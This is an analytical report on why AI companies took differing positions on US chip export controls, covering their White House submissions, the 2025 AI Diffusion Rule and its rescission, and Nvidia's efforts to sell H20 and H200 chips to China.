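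Respondents often raised export controls but wanted different things from them. Anthropic asked for stricter controls on chips. Meta opposed controls on open model weights, which anyone can download, arguing that such controls would weaken the United States and help China. The US Chamber of Commerce supported targeted controls but warned that burdensome ones would disadvantage American companies. *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary by the think tank American Action Forum, found that most commenters stressed the need for targeted controls, which could describe both Anthropic's position and the Chamber's.

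The Harvard classification cannot measure this disagreement. The instructions to the model list "export controls" among the typical phrases of a national security hawk, but do not tell it to record whether the writer supports or opposes them. A company that wanted to ban chip sales to China could therefore receive the same label as one that wanted to allow them. The paper also names Nvidia as a traditional Big Tech company but leaves it off the list of 16 that the model used, so any comment from Nvidia would have counted as Small Tech, alongside start-ups.

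The close reading also has errors. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime", but the wording in the copy Anthropic posted is "significantly harm". The submissions themselves are better evidence of what companies wanted than the labels are.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and would arrive during Trump's term. It presented export controls as a way to slow adversaries' development of such systems. Its first specific request was a control on the H20. Anthropic argued that the H20 is worse than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. It said developers now need to generate a great deal of text for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving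 rewards for good results.

Anthropic also wanted tighter rules for countries other than China. Under its proposal, a country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would require the country to align its export rules with American ones, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked the administration to consider lowering the Diffusion Rule's threshold for review, which let buyers in the middle tier of countries order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. It also wanted more money for enforcement by BIS and restrictions on the export of certain model weights.

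OpenAI (2025) also wrote that the American industry is approaching AGI. It said that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the American industry by 2030 and that the American lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing". But it described its export proposals in the language of a sales plan. It defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" as the countries that would prefer to build on American technology.

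OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers of countries but moving many more into the top one. The middle tier would contain only countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach China and its allies. OpenAI wanted to end the caps on the computing power a country could import, and to let some middle-tier buyers have advanced chips if they met the top tier's security standards and accepted further conditions. China would remain barred, and Washington would organise a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips.

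Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agreed about China but wanted opposite changes for almost every other country. They also differed on where to build data centres. Anthropic warned that American developers might move abroad for cheap energy, which could expose their models to theft or foreign pressure, and proposed adding 50 gigawatts of power for AI in the United States by 2027. It expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by then. OpenAI also wanted more infrastructure at home, but its export proposals would have made it much easier to build large data centres abroad.

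Google's main complaint was about its cloud business. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Google told the White House that the Diffusion Rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that Google asked for "balanced" export controls, more public investment in AI, and partnerships with national laboratories.

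Microsoft and Nvidia stated their views on chip exports most clearly outside the consultation. Thurrott's *Microsoft Calls on U.S. to Ease AI Export Restrictions* quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, arguing in February 2025 that the export rule's caps on fast-growing markets would give China a strategic advantage. Nvidia had criticized the rule in January, praising earlier governments for not dictating how companies design, market and sell mainstream computers. Nvidia is not among the 45 respondents in the Harvard close reading.

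| Company | Exports of chips and models | Computing power in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Control the H20; tighten rules for countries with a smuggling risk; restrict some model weights | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027 |
| OpenAI | Bar China; put more countries in the top tier; end country caps | More infrastructure and a modern grid |
| Google | "Balanced" controls; objects to the Diffusion Rule's burden on cloud providers | More federal and local investment |
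| Microsoft | In a separate statement, asks for looser limits on exports to allies and growing markets | Points to its own investment of over $50 billion in 2025 |
| Meta | No controls on open model weights; promote their export | Open models, so that firms without large data centres can use AI |
| Amazon | Treats open models as a security risk, according to Carvão and colleagues | More power generation and transmission; more investment in classified systems |
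| Nvidia | In a separate statement, opposes the Diffusion Rule | – |

The Amazon entry on exports has the weakest support in the table. To support it, Carvão and colleagues quote a passage about using AI for cyber defence, which does not address whether the government should restrict open models or chips.

The administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but later reversed that decision. When the administration published the finished plan in July, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations matched its own submission but objected to renewed H20 sales. It argued that a model's abilities increasingly depend on compute for inference, which memory bandwidth limits, and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth.

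Hacker and Pierson's reasoning about the Social Security Act implies that this objection is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than support for a rule that was coming anyway would be. The objection does not show why Anthropic wanted it, and the plan's overlap with Anthropic's submission does not show that Anthropic influenced the plan. The administration may have reached the same views independently, and on the H20 it did the opposite of what Anthropic asked.

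### Consistent coding is not the same as valid measurement

Using a better language model than the Harvard study did, and prompting it to identify who is for or against controls, would help researchers measure stated positions but would not reveal what a company believes. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tests how closely a model's reading of public comments matches the same respondents' answers to a survey.

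The researchers used a European Commission consultation on AI regulation that ran in 2020 and 2021. Of 857 submissions, 348 included both free text and answers to survey questions. A language model read each text and scored it from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of being able to explain an AI system's decisions. The researchers ran the model five times and got nearly identical scores, with agreement above 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

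But the scores barely correlated with the survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. This is partly because the prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Almost every text that mentioned safety expressed concern, so the model could not easily distinguish mild concern from strong concern.

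The mismatch also varied by type of respondent. Business associations sounded more worried in their texts than in their survey answers, by one point on a standardised scale. Public authorities sounded less worried in their texts, by 0.7 points, although there were only 15 of them. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that organisations write for several audiences at once. Regulators judge the argument, competitors watch for changes of position, and customers and investors look for signs of responsibility. They mention Anthropic as a company that emphasises catastrophic risks while offering its own safety framework as a model for others. The conventions of official submissions could also produce the gap, so they do not treat it as proof of strategy, and they do not assume that the survey shows what respondents really think.

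Like those five matching runs, the 85% agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini is evidence that the models apply the labels fairly consistently. Nobody compared the labels with an independent measure of the organisations' views, and none of the six worldviews indicates how soon an organisation expects superintelligence.

Anthropic worded its forecast differently for the White House and for a wider audience. In its submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. In the announcement of the submission on its website, it wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Both refer to the same essay by Amodei. The difference is small, but a researcher coding "belief in near superintelligence" would have to decide which version to count.

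### What the comments offer as evidence

If a forecast is the main reason for a policy, a company might be expected to support the forecast with evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract them.

Businesses gave fewer citations than most other groups. In comments of equal length, governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Businesses mainly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited laws about three times as often as individual firms did, and government documents about twice as often. This suggests that companies may leave legal argument to the associations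 that represent them.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

Anthropic and OpenAI both referred the White House to essays by their own chief executives for their expectations about advanced AI. Anthropic added that its forecast rested on "current research trajectories", and OpenAI described trends suggested by its own work. Relying on their own work is understandable, since the companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not, but it left officials with little way to check the forecasts independently of the companies urging them to act.

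Tran and colleagues classify businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy, and civil society groups as closer to "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. Their data do not fully support this classification, because they did not examine how commenters used each source and acknowledge that they cannot say what effect a citation was meant to have. A firm might cite few sources because it is hiding weak arguments, or because its best evidence is confidential.

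Companies also influence governments in ways other than submitting comments. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews to study some of these and examines the risk of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Interviews can cover private meetings and informal pressure that are missing from public archives, but they depend on what interviewees know and are willing to tell.

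### What lobbying disclosures can add

American companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports on their total lobbying spending, the subjects and bills they lobbied on, and the parts of the government they contacted. Because the law requires these reports, they are a useful check on what company leaders say. If a chief executive called chip exports a matter of national survival but the company never reported lobbying on them, there would be reason to doubt how much the issue mattered to the company.

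The reports do not have to show which side a company took, a weakness they share with the Harvard labels. Nvidia and Anthropic could both list export controls, or the GAIN AI Act (a 2025 bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips), while lobbying against each other.

Spending totals are just as hard to interpret. Companies do not have to divide their totals by subject, so one figure can include lobbying on copyright, taxes and chips. Meta or Amazon may spend more than Anthropic because it is larger and more laws affect it. An increase in spending could mean that a company's leader now expects superintelligence soon, that a new rule threatens its sales, or that the company has grown. The filings also do not have to name a chief executive who speaks directly to the president, because the law generally counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time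 lobbying for a client.

Timing is more informative than size. If a company first listed export controls just after a rule cut its revenue, that would favour self-interest as the explanation. Belief would be more likely if the company first listed them just after its leader's forecast changed, while the rules and its business stayed the same.

### Belief or market position

Three of the companies made requests that fit their interests better than their leaders' beliefs about AI. OpenAI asked for looser rules on third countries, although its expectation of AGI would justify strict ones. Google complained about the cost to cloud providers, although Demis Hassabis's forecast would support fairly strict controls. Meta opposed limits on the open models it publishes, although Mark Zuckerberg said a few months later that superintelligence was in sight.

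A company's market position therefore predicts what it asked for better than its belief that superintelligence is near. Anthropic and OpenAI both described very advanced AI as close, and both compete with Chinese developers. Yet Anthropic wanted more review of chip orders from third countries, while OpenAI wanted fewer limits, a difference their forecasts don't easily explain.

Belief could still explain the companies' positions. OpenAI argued that countries without access to American technology would turn to China's, and someone who sincerely thought so could expect AGI soon and still want to sell widely. On this view, the two developers disagreed about how to stay ahead of China, not about how much time was left. Belief also explains Anthropic's position on third countries somewhat better than self-interest does, because the company rents most of its computing power and stricter limits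 on where cloud companies could build offered it little obvious benefit. It may have gained indirectly if the limits kept more chips in the United States or slowed a competitor with larger plans abroad.

The other companies' positions do little to show whether belief or commercial interest is the better explanation. Both predict that Nvidia and Microsoft would oppose the Diffusion Rule, as they did, and the quoted passages from Amazon's submission do not address chip exports. The result in favour of market position therefore rests on three companies. Of these, Meta was arguing about model weights, and Hassabis does not run Google, so his beliefs may not determine its position.

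## The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

In their White House submissions, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed most clearly about countries that are neither close US allies nor under a US arms embargo. The Biden administration had written new rules for those countries in January 2025, a few days before it left office. Its earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing to the whole world because officials also wanted to control where companies built clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

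The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. BIS argued that advanced AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could strengthen cyberattacks, mass surveillance and foreign militaries. It expected scaling to continue, with leading developers building clusters many times larger than existing ones by the end of the decade, but gave no date for superintelligence.

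### Three tiers of countries

BIS sorted countries into three groups, usually called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company based in this tier could generally buy advanced chips without a licence, but it had to promise not to pass them to companies from outside the tier, or to rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

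The bottom tier contained China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the rules for them stayed as strict as before. Every other country was in the middle tier, including India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) but also, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, traditional American allies such as Poland and Israel.

Buyers in the middle tier could get chips in four ways, each with its own limit. BIS expressed most of the limits in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 and an H200 each have a TPP of about 15,800, so the limits are easy to convert into numbers of chips.

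| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| "National" validated company | 633 million per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| "Universal" validated company, based in the top tier | 25% of the company's computing power outside the top tier, and 7% in any one country there | Depends on the company's size |

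For a small order, the seller had to get a written statement from the buyer that its purchases from all sellers that year were within the limit, and send it to BIS. Sales through distributors did not qualify.

A larger order needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap, then refuse further licences. Perkins Coie, a law firm, also put the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government that gave Washington security assurances could double its country's cap.

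The other two routes were for data-centre owners that passed a security review. BIS set the national limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. It based the limits on a forecast that this size would grow eightfold in about two years.

The universal route mattered most to American cloud companies, which also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 500,000 abroad. No more than 250,000 of those could be in countries outside the top tier, and no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries.

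BIS also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies based in top-tier countries could store such weights in most of the world if they met security standards. Companies from middle-tier countries would need a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. Open models, including those Meta publishes, were exempt.

### What the companies wanted changed

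Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on 30 April, summarised the company's comments to BIS. Anthropic repeated its requests to the White House for a lower limit on small orders and more money for enforcement. It also asked to loosen the rule for middle-tier countries with secure data centres, so that they could get more chips through agreements between governments. It opposed any delay because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips before the May deadline.

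Anthropic argued that computing power doubles every two years, so controls that limit China to older chips put the country further behind each year. It wrote that by 2027, countries using older chips could pay ten times as much to train an AI system. At that rate of doubling, a tenfold gap takes six to seven years to open, so the estimate fits chips from about 2020 better than the H20, which Nvidia had been selling to China until that month. Anthropic also worried that data centres could move abroad, as solar-panel and battery manufacturing had.

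The argument for lowering the limit on small orders was that smugglers could make several purchases just below it. BIS had partly dealt with this by applying the limit to everything one buyer received in a year and excluding buyers with a Chinese parent company. But a smuggler willing to lie could set up several shell companies, each with its own allowance. Anthropic said Chinese firms were rapidly creating such companies in third countries. A lower limit would make this slower and more expensive, but it would also mean more paperwork for honest buyers.

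According to Fortune, OpenAI wanted a country added to the top tier only if its government committed to using AI in ways that give its citizens more freedom. OpenAI called this approach "commercial diplomacy" and described it as applying a "commercial growth lens" to export policy while keeping controls to protect the American lead.

Microsoft objected mainly to the caps. GeekWire reports that Brad Smith's examples of the problem included Switzerland, Greece, India, Singapore and the UAE, where Microsoft and other large technology companies operate. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race* (2025), Smith describes visiting Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's data centres in Poland. He writes that workers in Indiana were making the generators for it, yet Poland's leaders were asking why Washington had put their country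 in the second tier. According to Semafor (2025), he also said that Beijing was using the rule to persuade countries that they could not rely on the United States.

Google made a similar complaint. Just Security reports that the company wanted officials to consider how any new rule would affect American market share, as well as the burden on American cloud providers.

The rule did give Microsoft and Google some advantages. In the example above, a large American company could place 70,000 chips in a middle-tier country, while all ordinary licence holders there shared 50,000. Local competitors could grow beyond that limit only by passing a security review of their own. Both companies still opposed the rule, presumably because they expected to lose more from limits on their own growth than to gain from limits on smaller rivals.

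Nvidia had no such offsetting benefit, since every cap limited its sales. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, quotes Jensen Huang warning the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the controls were already pushing the American chip industry out of China, and that the Diffusion Rule would force it to "retreat from the rest of the world" as well. He exaggerated, because sales to companies from top-tier countries had no cap and validated companies elsewhere could buy hundreds of thousands of chips. It was harder to dismiss his other point, that Huawei was building AI data centres in third countries and that customers who could not get American chips might turn to it.

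### Nvidia accuses Anthropic

To illustrate its warning about smuggling, Anthropic wrote that some smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and others had packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson responded within two days that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smugglers hiding "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways.

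The spokesperson added that China has half of the world's AI researchers. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025) quotes the next sentence in full: "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Nolan took this as accusing Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators. The sentence names only America, but it is hard to read any other way in a statement about Anthropic.

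Anthropic replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company". It stood by its submission and said shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

Nvidia had responded to the claim that was easier to dispute. Its spokesperson was presumably describing whole servers, but a single processor is small enough to hide under clothing. More importantly, the quoted reply did not address the documented smuggling cases Anthropic had also written about, which involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

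Anthropic and Nvidia each implied that the other cared mainly about its own business. Their quarrel is poor evidence of either's motives, because each company's beliefs and commercial interests both favoured the position it took. Anthropic did take some risk by antagonising Nvidia, whose chips it needs, but its dependence was limited because it could also run its models on chips designed by Amazon and Google.

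### Withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as the main reasons that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. On the same day it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and on how companies could keep chips from being diverted.

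The second reason was close to what Smith had written in February, but that does not show that Microsoft persuaded the administration, which had its own reasons to drop a Biden policy. The administration also did not do quite what OpenAI had asked, since OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but amend them. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the withdrawal opened the way to working on AI with countries that the rule would have limited. Such work with the UAE began within days.

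### OpenAI's plans abroad

Altman and Amodei both expected very powerful AI soon, so their disagreement over the rule needs some other explanation. Altman's forecast of a "few thousand days", counted from September 2024, would end in 2030 at the earliest, a few years after Anthropic's date. But OpenAI had also described the American lead over China as shrinking, so both companies had an urgent reason to protect it.

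OpenAI had a commercial reason to want looser rules. On 8 May 2025, a week before the compliance date, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Brad Smith. Altman accepted that some export limits were necessary, but argued that as much of the world as possible should adopt the whole American "stack", from chips to applications. Two weeks later OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts would be ready in 2026.

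If each chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the project's 200-megawatt first phase could run about 100,000 chips and the full gigawatt about 500,000. The UAE's ordinary cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, so the first phase alone would have exceeded it. A validated Emirati company could have owned the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, well short of the full project. An American company using the universal route could have put 500,000 chips in the UAE only if it owned more than seven million in total. Newer chips perform more operations for the same power, so the project would have reached the limits even sooner.

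OpenAI's submission fits these plans closely. It asked the White House to end country caps, the part of the rule that was most awkward for a very large data centre in a single country. The company filed the submission two months before it announced Stargate UAE, but it already had ties to Abu Dhabi. In January, MGX, an Emirati investment company, had joined SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI as one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. The commercial interest therefore existed before the policy request and could have helped cause it.

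The UAE is also an odd partner for a policy of spreading democratic AI. It is a federation of hereditary monarchies with no political parties, and would struggle to meet OpenAI's test for the top tier. The project did not strictly contradict OpenAI's position, because OpenAI had proposed letting some middle-tier buyers have advanced chips if they met security standards. Still, the project suggests that security and money mattered more than citizens' freedoms when OpenAI chose where to build.

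If Altman sincerely believed that countries without American AI would turn to China's, that belief would also explain both the data centre and the policy.

Microsoft also wanted the caps removed, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, is sceptical of claims about AGI. OpenAI agreed with Microsoft, which had similar plans abroad but a different view of AGI, and disagreed with Anthropic, which shared its view of AGI but had no comparable plans. Both comparisons suggest that business interests explain the companies' positions better than beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The comparison with Microsoft is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and the two companies' interests overlapped.

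### Do controls work?

Altman and Amodei also disagree about how much controls can achieve. In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that the United States might be underestimating China. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won't hold back* quotes him as saying of the controls, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He said a government might restrict the wrong thing, or people might build their own chip factories or find other workarounds. He also thought China could probably build inference capacity faster than the United States.

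Amodei had argued the opposite in January. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* quotes his essay on DeepSeek, in which he wrote that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. He took DeepSeek's success with limited hardware as a sign that the controls were working. Anthropic made the same point in an April post, citing DeepSeek's own complaints about a shortage of chips.

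This could be a real cause of the disagreement. A leader who thinks China will get enough computing power anyway has little reason to make Poland or the UAE wait for chips, whatever he thinks about superintelligence. Altman's remark is also some evidence of what he believes, because it did not obviously help OpenAI. Controls on China hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors, so he had a reason to praise them.

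In March, though, OpenAI wanted to keep China barred from American chips and asked Washington to organise a worldwide ban on Huawei's. That request is odd if Altman already thought such measures fail. Either he became more doubtful between March and August, in which case his doubts cannot explain the March proposals, or he already had doubts that OpenAI left out of its submission. His remarks also don't settle what policy should follow. Anthropic agreed that chips get past the controls, and concluded that the government should enforce them better.

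### Different dangers

The two men may also fear different things. Altman mainly argues that either democracies or authoritarian governments will shape AI, so a democratic version has to reach other countries first. According to The Next Web, he sees exporting American AI as a security measure, while Anthropic's approach is to keep the most powerful hardware scarce and treat wide distribution as "a risk to be managed". Both companies worry about China, but under Altman's approach a data centre in a friendly country adds to American influence, while under Anthropic's it is one more place from which someone could steal a model or divert chips.

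Both men seem to take the danger seriously, since both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They differ in where they think the danger lies. The evidence for that difference consists mostly of the arguments they made for their export policies, so using it to explain those policies would be circular. Evidence from before either company had much to gain or lose would be more useful, such as notes or letters from the years when both men worked at OpenAI.

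According to an undated article in The Next Web, published after August 2025, Altman was still calling for more data centres, clearer rules on foreign investment and the early spread of American AI to allied countries. Despite his doubts about controls, he had not adopted Huang's view that the United States should sell more chips to China, and he still favoured exports to friendly states alongside controls on others.

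The article observes that both positions suit the companies' interests. The states Altman regards as friendly are also potential OpenAI customers, and Anthropic benefits when few companies can build the most capable models. The article also repeats Business Insider's caution that observers have sharpened the contrast between the two men.

Of the three possible reasons, the evidence is strongest for OpenAI's plans abroad, because the plans existed early and matched the details of what the company requested, but the other two may also have contributed. The disagreement over the Diffusion Rule shows that expecting superintelligence soon is not enough to determine a leader's position on export controls. An explanation of Altman's and Amodei's positions based on their beliefs also has to include whether each thinks controls work, and whether he thinks American chips in third countries spread American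 influence or help China catch up. It is much harder to establish when they came to hold those beliefs than when they made a forecast, and both men had commercial reasons to hold them.

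## Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China, 2022–2026

Altman came to doubt that export controls would hold China back, but unlike Huang, he did not ask Washington to allow more chip sales there. Huang kept asking while the rules changed several times and Nvidia's AI chip sales in China fell almost to nothing.

Nvidia began by redesigning its chips to stay within US export limits. In August 2022, a few weeks before the first controls became public, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips in China. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. It then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, and when the October 2023 rule restricted both, it made the H20. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit and China could still use it for AI, she would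 control the new chip the next day.

The redesigns were legal. They show that Nvidia wanted to sell as much in China as the rules allowed, but they reveal little about what Huang expected from AI, because almost anyone running a chip company would have done the same.

### The H20, April to October 2025

When the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia first estimated that it would lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. The final charge was $4.5 billion, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report for the year to January 2026. Nvidia told investors in May that the requirement would also reduce H20 sales by about $8 billion in the following quarter.

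The administration reversed its decision in July, shortly after Huang met Trump at the White House, and announced in August that the government would take 15% of the proceeds. Fortune reported later that month that officials had not yet published a regulation implementing the payment.

By then Beijing had become the bigger obstacle. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia eventually sold about $60 million of H20s under the new licences, a little over 1% of what it had written off. In October, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

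### The H200, December 2025 to October 2026

Trump's approval of the H200 in December 2025 allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. The government collects its 25% through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the licence requires an inspection in the United States before they go to China, and Nvidia has to pay the tariff when they enter the United States. This arrangement may be a way around the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports.

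Nvidia then needed permission from two governments. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* reports that in January Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s. Washington licensed a small quantity in February. In March Huang said he had orders from many Chinese customers and was restarting production. Kanchwala (2026), in *Nvidia Fires Up H200 AI Chip Production for China*, cites reports of orders for more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each. Those orders would be worth about $54 billion, close to the $50 billion at which Huang had valued the whole Chinese market.

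Very few of these chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers by then. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what their American licences allowed. Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, cites a Financial Times report that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. China's state planning agency still had to approve each purchase. Shipments were growing by October, but Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

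### How much money was at stake

| Nvidia's financial year | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| To January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| To January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

These figures come from *Segment Information*, a note in the same Nvidia annual report, which sorts customers by the location of their headquarters. The figures include gaming chips and other products that never needed a licence, and perhaps chips that Chinese companies used in other countries. Nvidia's older filings sorted customers by billing address, which gave lower totals of $7.1 billion for the year to January 2022 and $5.8 billion for the following year. The change of method probably explains why The Decoder's *Beijing approves Nvidia's H200 chip sales* put China's former share of revenue at 13%.

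China was therefore an important market, but one Nvidia could afford to lose. Nvidia's Chinese revenue fell by a fifth in the year to January 2026, while its total revenue rose by 65%. On the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* in August 2026, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that H200s for China had brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, and had lowered the company's profit margin. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* reports that in the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of chips of the H200's generation to China, about 2% of its data-centre revenue.

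Nvidia was also short of supply. Kress told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% the next year but that Nvidia expected only about 70%, because it could not make enough chips. A company in that position has little to gain this year from a new market for old ones, apart from clearing stock. (Nvidia did have about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly meant for China and worth around $13.5 billion at the price reported in March.)

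If self-interest explains Huang's persistence, it is mostly a long-term interest in keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's products and denying Huawei a protected home market. He argues for sales mainly on these same two grounds.

### Does China already have enough computing power?

Huang made the argument at length in April 2026 in *Jensen Huang*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from public release because the model could find security flaws in software. Patel said he was undecided about chip sales and was playing devil's advocate. He asked whether it would be dangerous for China to have the chips to train and run such a model.

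Huang replied that it already did. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of fairly ordinary hardware, and that China had plenty of such hardware. Chinese chips are less efficient than Nvidia's newest, but he argued that a country with abundant electricity can make up for this by connecting more of them. He added that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that better algorithms have contributed more to progress than better hardware.

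Decent evidence supports part of this. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released K3, which Goel describes as almost rivalling the best American models. Chinese companies also increasingly run their finished models on domestic chips.

Most Chinese AI companies still train on Nvidia's chips. When Beijing prepared to admit some H200s, analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that it wanted to ease a "training bottleneck". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes leaked, unconfirmed remarks that DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000. The reported orders for two million H200s also suggest that Chinese companies did not think they had enough chips.

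Huang's point about electricity weakens his argument, because if China has more power and data-centre space than it can fill, it lacks chips, and every chip Nvidia sells there adds to its computing power. Patel made this objection and also pointed out that quantity matters after training, because a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang answered that Patel was treating a small addition as decisive. He then said that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with China having plenty. Kahl's estimates of the American and Chinese shares of the world's computing power imply a ratio of only seven to one.

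Huang needs to show that more compute would make no difference to China. China clearly has enough to train very good models, but it doesn't follow that more wouldn't matter.

### Do bans build up Huawei?

Huang's second premise is that companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, giving it the revenue to improve. He told Patel that Huawei had just had a record year and that several Chinese chip companies had gone public. Nvidia tells its shareholders the same. Lilly's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars* quotes Kress warning in February 2026 that Chinese competitors were "making progress" and could change the structure of the industry.

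Amodei replies that China will build its own chips regardless. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry years before the 2022 controls. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that China is still several years from making frontier chips in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive in those same years.

The H200 episode supports Amodei on the first point. Washington allowed the sales, but Beijing kept the market mostly closed to give Chinese chipmakers customers. This evidence is not conclusive, because the United States had already cut off one chip after another, giving Beijing good reason to distrust the supply. Huang could fairly say that the earlier bans caused the later caution. He said that the damage had already happened but that it was not too late.

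The leaked DeepSeek remarks suggest that Huawei can sell every chip it makes. If so, production limits its sales, and for some time extra sales by Nvidia would give China more computing power without taking customers from Huawei. Huang's case is stronger over ten years, because a large home market pays for research and factories.

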